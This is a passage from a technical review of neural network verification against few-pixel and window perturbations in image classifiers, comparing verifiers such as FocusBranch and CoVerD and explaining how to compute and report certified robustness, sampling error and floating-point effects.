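A candidate is a correctly classified picture with no known counterexample that changes only the permitted number of pixels. Deng and colleagues searched for counterexamples with the σ-zero attack and also excluded pictures for which any of the verifiers had found one. For five pixels, FocusBranch proved 87.2% of the candidates on the fully connected networks and 85.9% on the convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the improved CoVerD. FocusBranch's successful proofs took an average of 75 seconds on the fully connected networks and 151 seconds on the convolutional ones.

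These percentages are not certified accuracies, because they leave out the pictures that are known to fail. The full results for five pixels are:

| Outcome | Fully connected, 600 checks | Convolutional, 500 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without any change | 2 | 40 |
| Counterexample known | 177 | 141 |
| Proved | 367 | 274 |
| Undecided | 54 | 45 |

Certified accuracy is therefore 61% for the fully connected networks and 55% for the convolutional ones. Five of the six fully connected networks had also been trained to withstand changes to a few pixels, which makes proofs easier. FocusBranch proved 69% of the candidates on the sixth network.

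The comparison on convolutional networks reflects the use of the hardware more than the method. FocusBranch computes bounds for hundreds of nodes at once, which the improved CoVerD can't do. Deng and colleagues repeated the five- and six-pixel tests, along with three-pixel tests on the two networks that had only ten pictures, on a single processor without parallel computation. FocusBranch still proved more cases on fully connected networks (292 compared with 197), but fewer on convolutional ones (140 compared with 155). Results also varied between runs. On one network, a repeat changed FocusBranch's count from 15 to 18 and the improved CoVerD's from 18 to 12.

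On fully connected networks, for three to six pixels combined, FocusBranch proved 1,599 cases, plain mixed-integer programming proved 1,245, and the improved CoVerD proved 1,235. The improved CoVerD therefore isn't clearly the strongest alternative on these networks either. Mixed-integer programming proved no cases on the convolutional networks.

FocusBranch reaches its limits quickly as t grows. At six pixels, it proved 57% of the candidates overall and only four of 47 on one of the Fashion-MNIST networks. Deng and colleagues tested the two remaining networks only with three pixels. FocusBranch proved eight of nine candidates on the largest, an MNIST network with 34,688 units, at an average of 13 minutes each, and four of five on the CIFAR-10 network. Three colour pixels have nine free values, and the bounds were already so loose that the tool relied heavily on mixed-integer programming.

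Deng and colleagues also found that auto_LiRPA, a widely used program for bound propagation, reported proofs for some pictures with known counterexamples. The mathematical method is valid, but the program's routine for few-pixel changes assumes that inputs lie between 0 and 1. Some of the networks rescale inputs to a different range, so the proofs covered the wrong set of changes.

### What the stronger guarantee costs

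A 2 by 2 window and an L0 perturbation with t = 4 both allow changes to up to four pixels. Checking every window on an MNIST digit takes 729 proofs, each with four free pixels. CoVerD's example run for four scattered pixels started with 292,561 blocks, about 400 times as many, with an average of 34 free pixels per block. FocusBranch's successful four-pixel proofs took between half a second and 135 seconds on average, depending on the network. On fully connected networks, it processes up to 4,000 small nodes at a time, so it could compute bounds for all 729 windows in a single batch.

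The gap is much wider when each proof has the same number of free pixels. A 5 by 5 window has 576 positions, but covering every group of five pixels takes at least 45.9 million 25-pixel blocks. Proofs for scattered pixels are also likely to be harder in a convolutional network, because the pixels can affect more of the first layer's outputs. With 3 by 3 filters, a 5 by 5 window affects 49 outputs per channel, while 25 scattered pixels can affect up to 225.

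The four-pixel proof covers every group of up to four pixels, whether they form a 2 by 2 window, form a line or are scattered. It doesn't cover 3 by 3 windows, which have nine pixels and would need an L0 proof with t = 9. FocusBranch already leaves many pictures undecided at t = 6, so a window check is the only practical choice of the two for a sticker or a spot of dirt, unless it is tiny.

The L0 proof is worth the computation it takes when the changes are few but can be anywhere. Examples include several dead sensor pixels, or an attacker who can edit a stored picture and picks the most harmful pixels, wherever they are. Even then, the picture has to be small and the network modest. For larger networks, a defence that classifies many partly hidden copies of the picture and takes a vote may be more practical.

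A few-pixel attack and the window check are worth running first, because FocusBranch may take a long time to find a counterexample. It processes every node at one level before going deeper, and only the deepest nodes reach the solver that returns counterexamples.

Covering designs can also reduce the work of checking two separate windows, with window positions as the points instead of pixels. The 729 positions of a 2 by 2 window form 265,356 pairs, and a group of ten positions contains 45 of them. Covering every pair therefore takes at least 5,897 groups, and each proof must allow up to 40 pixels to vary. Whether this is faster than checking the pairs one by one depends on how often the larger proofs succeed, which a verifier can estimate by sampling, as Calzone does.

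## Computing, reporting and reading window robustness results

An invented example shows how to turn the raw outcomes of a window check into a defensible figure. Suppose someone draws 100 digits at random from the MNIST test pictures that a network labels correctly. They check a 5 by 5 window with full-range pixel values at all 576 positions of each digit, against every rival class. Of the 57,600 checks, 57,312 are proved, 230 are refuted and 58 are undecided. Sixty pictures have a proof at every position, 30 have at least one counterexample, and the other ten have undecided positions but no known counterexample. The network labels 95% of the full test set correctly.

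All of the following figures are arithmetically correct:

| Figure | Calculation | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 57,312 of 57,542 | Positions with a proof, leaving out undecided ones |
| 99.5% | 57,312 of 57,600 | Positions with a proof |
| 70% | 70 of 100 | Pictures without a known counterexample |
| 66.7% | 60 of 90 | Pictures with a complete proof, leaving out undecided ones |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | Correctly labelled pictures with a complete proof |
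| 57% | 95% of 60% | Estimated certified accuracy on all test pictures |

### Why "99.5% robust" is the wrong summary

A picture passes only if all 576 window positions have a proof, and 288 of the 57,600 positions lack one. If all 288 were on one picture, 99 of the 100 pictures would pass, but if every picture had at least one, none would. A 99.5% rate by window is therefore compatible with any rate from 0% to 99% by picture.

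The window rate also depends on how much empty space the pictures contain. Adding ten blank pixels on every side of each digit would create 1,360 extra positions per picture. If they all passed, the window rate would rise to 99.85%, but the same 40 pictures would still lack a complete proof. Stopping at the first counterexample would also change the window rate, because the program would skip the remaining positions on pictures that fail.

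The window rate means that if a spot of dirt lands at a random position on one of these 100 pictures, there is at least a 99.5% chance that no pixel values within it could change the label. But an attacker can choose the position, and a claim of local robustness has to hold for the worst position.

### Undecided pictures and time limits

Any of the ten undecided pictures could be robust, so between 60% and 70% of the 100 pictures are robust. This corresponds to between 57% and 66.5% of all test pictures, before allowing for sampling error.

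Leaving out the ten undecided pictures gives 66.7%, which would be a fair estimate only if those pictures resembled the others. They probably don't, because verifiers tend to run out of time on the hardest cases. The 70% figure counts all ten as robust without proof.

The choice of denominator also matters in published results. In the study of the Airbus classifier, Elboher and colleagues set a limit of 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per picture. They proved robustness to brightness changes of up to 0.1 for 1,073 of the 1,342 test pictures. The certified accuracy is therefore 80%. The same 1,073 pictures are 94% of the 1,145 that the classifier labels correctly and 98% of the 1,097 in their results.

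A time limit also makes the result depend on the verifier and the computer. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) studies changes such as shear, which slants a picture. It counts how many of the first 100 correctly classified pictures a verifier could certify within 20 minutes. For shear, the count fell from 76 to 4 when the limit on the change rose from 0.1 to 0.2. The count alone doesn't show how many of the other 96 pictures have counterexamples and how many timed out, so 4 is a lower bound on the number of robust pictures.

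A high score in a verification competition means that a tool settled many tasks, not that the networks were robust. Under the VNN-COMP rules that Kaulen and colleagues describe, every task has a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns ten points, an undecided result earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150.

### Sampling error

The 100 pictures are a sample, so another 100 would probably give a slightly different result. For 60 successes out of 100, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval, gives a 95% interval of 50% to 69%. This interval estimates the share of all correctly labelled pictures from the same source that this verifier would prove robust within the same time limit.

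The undecided pictures add a separate uncertainty. If all ten were robust, the count would be 70 out of 100, with an interval of 60% to 78%. Allowing for both uncertainties, the true share of robust pictures could plausibly be from 50% to 78%. More computing time can settle the undecided pictures, but reducing the sampling error requires a larger sample. The interval around 60% would extend about three percentage points each way with 1,000 pictures, and about one with 10,000.

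Using the 57,600 checks as the sample size gives an interval of 99.4% to 99.6%, which is too narrow because positions on the same picture aren't independent. A digit with a small margin may fail at several neighbouring positions for the same reason.

Many window experiments use even fewer pictures. When Guo and colleagues tested OccRob, for example, 24 of 30 digits withstood changes of up to 0.10 inside a 5 by 5 window. The 95% interval for 24 out of 30 is 63% to 90%, but this assumes a random sample, and they took the first 30 pictures.

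### Results that look better than they are

Proving that a picture's label cannot change to one particular rival class is easier than proving that it cannot change at all. The 91% that Nakagawa and colleagues report is a rate for the easier kind of proof. Suppose a verifier can rule out each of nine rivals for 91% of pictures. If the same 9% fail against every rival, 91% of pictures are fully proved. If a different 9% fail against each rival, 81% fail against some rival and only 19% are fully proved. The VNN-COMP rules avoid this problem by defining a counterexample as a picture that gets any other label. Phrases such as "target class" or "runner-up class" in a paper are a reason to check which rivals its proofs cover.

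The choice of pictures can affect the result just as much. Restricting the test to correctly labelled pictures is reasonable if the report also gives the ordinary accuracy. Picking pictures with large margins, or replacing those that time out, raises the result without making the classifier more robust. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues could verify few pictures for a CIFAR-10 network. They chose not to add pictures selected for being easy to verify, because the results would then no longer generalise. Checking only a blank corner is a similar shortcut, which readers can usually detect from the number of window positions checked.

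Verification takes less computation on shrunken images, but shrinking them changes the task. An MNIST digit reduced to 14 by 14 pixels has only 100 positions for a 5 by 5 window, and each window covers 12.8% of the image instead of 3.2% at full size. The classifier is also different, or at least receives different inputs, so a proof for it doesn't transfer to the full-size classifier, even if both use the same digits. The clearest sign that images were shrunk is input dimensions that differ from the usual ones for the dataset. Unusually low accuracy is another.

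Comparisons between methods are only meaningful if the methods prove the same property. FocusBranch's certified accuracy of 61% for five scattered pixels can't be compared directly with the constructed 57% for 5 by 5 windows, because neither perturbation set contains the other. Notation can also cause confusion, because Deng and colleagues use epsilon in an appendix for the number of pixels that may change, whereas most papers use it for the largest change in a pixel's value.

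The ranking of two networks can depend on the limit on perturbation size, even when the kind of perturbation is the same. Bosman and colleagues measured L-infinity robustness on correctly classified MNIST training pictures. With the limit, epsilon, set to 0.012, one network was robust on 100% of them and another on 93%. At epsilon = 0.04, the first was robust on 49% and the second on 66%. A window study can avoid this problem by reporting results for several window sizes or several limits on the pixel values.

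### From the camera to the network's input

Most verifiers start at the network's input, but a real sticker or spot of dirt affects the picture earlier. Software may crop, rescale or compress it before the network receives it, and each step can change which inputs the sticker or dirt affects.

Suppose a program shrinks a camera picture from 224 by 224 to 28 by 28 pixels by averaging blocks of 8 by 8. A 40 by 40 patch covers exactly 5 by 5 blocks if its edges line up with theirs. If the patch moves one pixel right and one pixel down, it touches 6 by 6 blocks, and a proof for 5 by 5 windows no longer applies to it.

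There is a general formula for this. Let the patch be m pixels wide, let the program shrink each side by a factor of b, and let each pixel of the small picture depend on an area w pixels wide. These areas start every b pixels. By the same count as for the bands in derandomized smoothing, the patch affects at most (m + w − 1)/b columns of the small picture, rounded up, and at most as many rows. For b = 8, this gives:

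| Camera patch | Affected inputs with plain averaging (w = 8) | Affected inputs with a smoother filter (w = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 2 by 2 | 5 by 5 |
| 33 by 33 | 5 by 5 | 8 by 8 |
| 40 by 40 | 6 by 6 | 9 by 9 |

A complete 5 by 5 check at the network's input therefore covers camera patches of up to 33 by 33 pixels with plain averaging, but only 9 by 9 with the smoother filter.

Some preprocessing spreads a change inside the window over the whole picture. For example, a program may subtract each picture's average brightness from all its pixels. Turning a black 5 by 5 window white on a 28 by 28 picture raises the average by 25/784, or 0.032, so every pixel outside the window falls by 0.032, and no window smaller than the picture covers the change.

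The best solution is to include the preprocessing in the proof. Averaging and subtracting the mean are linear, so they can be added as layers in front of the network, and the verifier can work directly with the camera picture. A 33 by 33 grey-scale patch has 1,089 free pixels, but with plain averaging they affect the network only through 25 averages. JPEG compression is harder to include because it rounds numbers. If the proof leaves out any of these steps, the report should limit its claim to changes at the network's input.

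### Proofs for exact numbers and programs that round

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers. Computers usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven significant digits, and round after nearly every operation. The order of additions can therefore affect the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^24 and then subtracting 2^24 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1.

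Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example from inside a network. The SoftSign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x rises. But in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. An error this size matters only if the margin is extremely small or later calculations magnify it.

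Jia and Rinard (2020) looked for such small margins deliberately in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They took 64 MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures that a complete verifier had proved robust, and darkened each one until the verifier could only just prove it robust. They searched for counterexamples using five ways of running the network in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library. They found counterexamples in 82 of 320 cases, even though the verifier had ruled them all out.

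The 26% comes from pictures that Jia and Rinard had moved to the edge of what the verifier could prove, so it isn't an error rate for ordinary pictures. An incomplete verifier based on linear bounds proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST pictures but none of the darkened ones, so its looser bounds kept it from making these errors. The largest margin the search overcame was 0.00032. Recording the lowest proved margin for each picture therefore helps, because a proof with a margin of 0.5 is much less likely to fail through rounding than one with a margin of 0.000001, at least for an ordinary network.

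More recent experiments also suggest that the danger is small for ordinary networks and pictures. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that bounds how fast the margin can change and issues certificates covering all changes up to a given L2 distance. Murray found false certificates for three networks, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the usual distances, such as 0.3 for MNIST, an attack on ordinary 8-bit test pictures found none.

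The result was different when Murray altered the networks' weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33% of test pictures correctly, compared with 98.40% before. But 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false, as were 7.9% of those for an altered CIFAR-10 network. A comfortable margin alone is therefore not enough to verify a network from an untrusted source.

Murray also developed a certifier that adds a proved limit on the rounding error. It takes milliseconds per picture and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measurements made before deployment recover most of the loss. However, it handles only fully connected networks and L2 perturbations. A full-range 5 by 5 window allows an L2 distance of up to 5, so a certificate for a distance of 0.3 can't replace a window check.

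A verifier that controls its own rounding errors can still prove a bound that holds for the exact network but not for the network as it runs on a particular system. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make this distinction in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that behave normally on some systems and misclassify nearly everything on others. Every verifier they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least one of these networks. The numerical precision, software library, processor and number of pictures processed at once can all affect the network's calculations.

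Szász and colleagues expect a verifier to need strong assumptions about the system to give a reliable guarantee. If the precision, rounding rules and order of operations are fixed, bound propagation can follow exactly the same operations and allow for rounding at each one. Jia and Rinard instead suggest restricting the network to coarse steps so that rounding errors disappear. Binarized networks are an extreme case of this approach.

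Verifying the program code directly would be the most thorough approach, but it isn't practical yet for most image classifiers. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 tasks, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. Each tool had 900 seconds per task. On average, the tools gave a correct answer in 11% of cases, a wrong one in 3%, and none in the rest. CBMC solved the most tasks, 371, but gave 121 wrong answers. ESBMC solved 162 with no wrong answers. Its 2025 version solved 231 with ten wrong answers, and its 2026 version solved 114 with none.

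A single run of the deployed program shows whether a counterexample changes the label. Kaulen and colleagues discard the outputs that tools report with their counterexamples and run the network again on each picture. A window study should do the same with the deployed classifier, including any preprocessing. If the label doesn't change, the counterexample refutes robustness only for the exact version of the network, and the result for the deployed program is undecided.

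### What the results suggest about other pictures

A window proof for one photograph of a sign doesn't cover another taken a second later unless all the differences between them fit inside one window. The sampling interval applies to new pictures only as an estimate of the average, and only if they come from the same source as the sample. An interval for MNIST digits, for example, doesn't apply to photographs of digits written on envelopes.

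Bosman and colleagues studied how well robustness on known pictures predicts robustness on new ones. For each picture, they estimated the critical epsilon, the largest L-infinity limit at which the label is certain to stay the same. They searched over about 200 limits, which gave them a distribution of critical epsilons for each network instead of a single pass rate. When the verifier could not settle a limit, they used the last one it had proved. For example, if it proved 0.003, timed out at 0.005 and found a counterexample at 0.007, they recorded 0.003. Unsettled limits affected 61 of 2,301 cases in their main MNIST experiments.

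One study compared up to 100 training pictures with up to 100 test pictures for each of 12 fully connected MNIST networks and found no statistically significant difference. It concludes that the distribution for the training pictures is enough to analyse a network's overall robustness. That conclusion is too strong for samples of this size, because even with 100 pictures in each group, the test detects a difference only if the shares of pictures below some epsilon differ by at least about 19 percentage points. The result is encouraging, but the test could easily have missed smaller differences.

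For 11 of the 12 networks, the values were also compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms follow a bell curve. If this holds, a modest sample is enough to estimate the pass rate at limits nobody has checked. But most networks trained to withstand attacks didn't follow this pattern, and neither did convolutional networks in general. For many CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign networks, verification took too long to give reliable distributions.

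Results for individual pictures also varied between networks. On test pictures, the average rank correlation between two networks' critical epsilons was 0.39 (1 would mean that both networks rank the pictures identically). A proof for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, and a retrained network has to be checked again.

The same method could work for windows. For each picture, a verifier would search for the largest epsilon at which no change within a 5 by 5 window, at any position, alters the classification. The report would show the share of pictures that pass at each epsilon. A separate test would be needed to see whether the largest epsilons follow a log-normal distribution, because Bosman and colleagues allowed every pixel to change in their experiments.

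A guarantee about uncollected pictures requires a mathematical description of them. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) proposes using a generative model, a program that turns random numbers into pictures. A classifier is (ε, δ)-robust if, with probability at least 1 − δ over random draws of these numbers, it correctly labels every picture produced by changing the numbers by up to ε. This covers far more pictures than a fixed test set, but the result depends on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones. The definition would need adapting for windows because the changes apply to the random numbers instead of the pixels.

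### What a report should state

The table lists the information that readers need to interpret a window result, with entries for the constructed example.

| Item | Constructed example |
|---|---|
| Classifier | A named version of the network, with 95% accuracy on the full test set |
| Pictures | 100 MNIST test digits, drawn at random from those labelled correctly |
| Input and preprocessing | 28 by 28 pixels, with changes made at the network's input |
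| Window and positions | 5 by 5, stride 1, all 576 positions |
| Permitted values | Every pixel in the window takes any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others |
| Rival classes | All nine |
| Verifier | Name, version, hardware and a limit of 60 seconds per position |
| Results by picture | 60 proved, 30 refuted, 10 undecided |
| Sampling error | 95% interval of 50% to 69% for the share with a complete proof |
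| Arithmetic | Proofs assume exact real numbers; the deployed program confirmed a counterexample for each refuted picture |

The report can give the window rate as well, as long as it isn't called robustness. The sampling interval belongs in a separate sentence, because it is an estimate and not part of what the verifier proved. For the constructed example, the main result could read:

"We tested 100 randomly chosen MNIST test digits that the network labels correctly, each 28 by 28 pixels. For 60 of them, we proved, assuming exact arithmetic, that no change within any single 5 by 5 window can alter the label if pixel values stay between 0 and 1. We found counterexamples for 30 digits, and the other 10 remained undecided at a limit of 60 seconds per window position."
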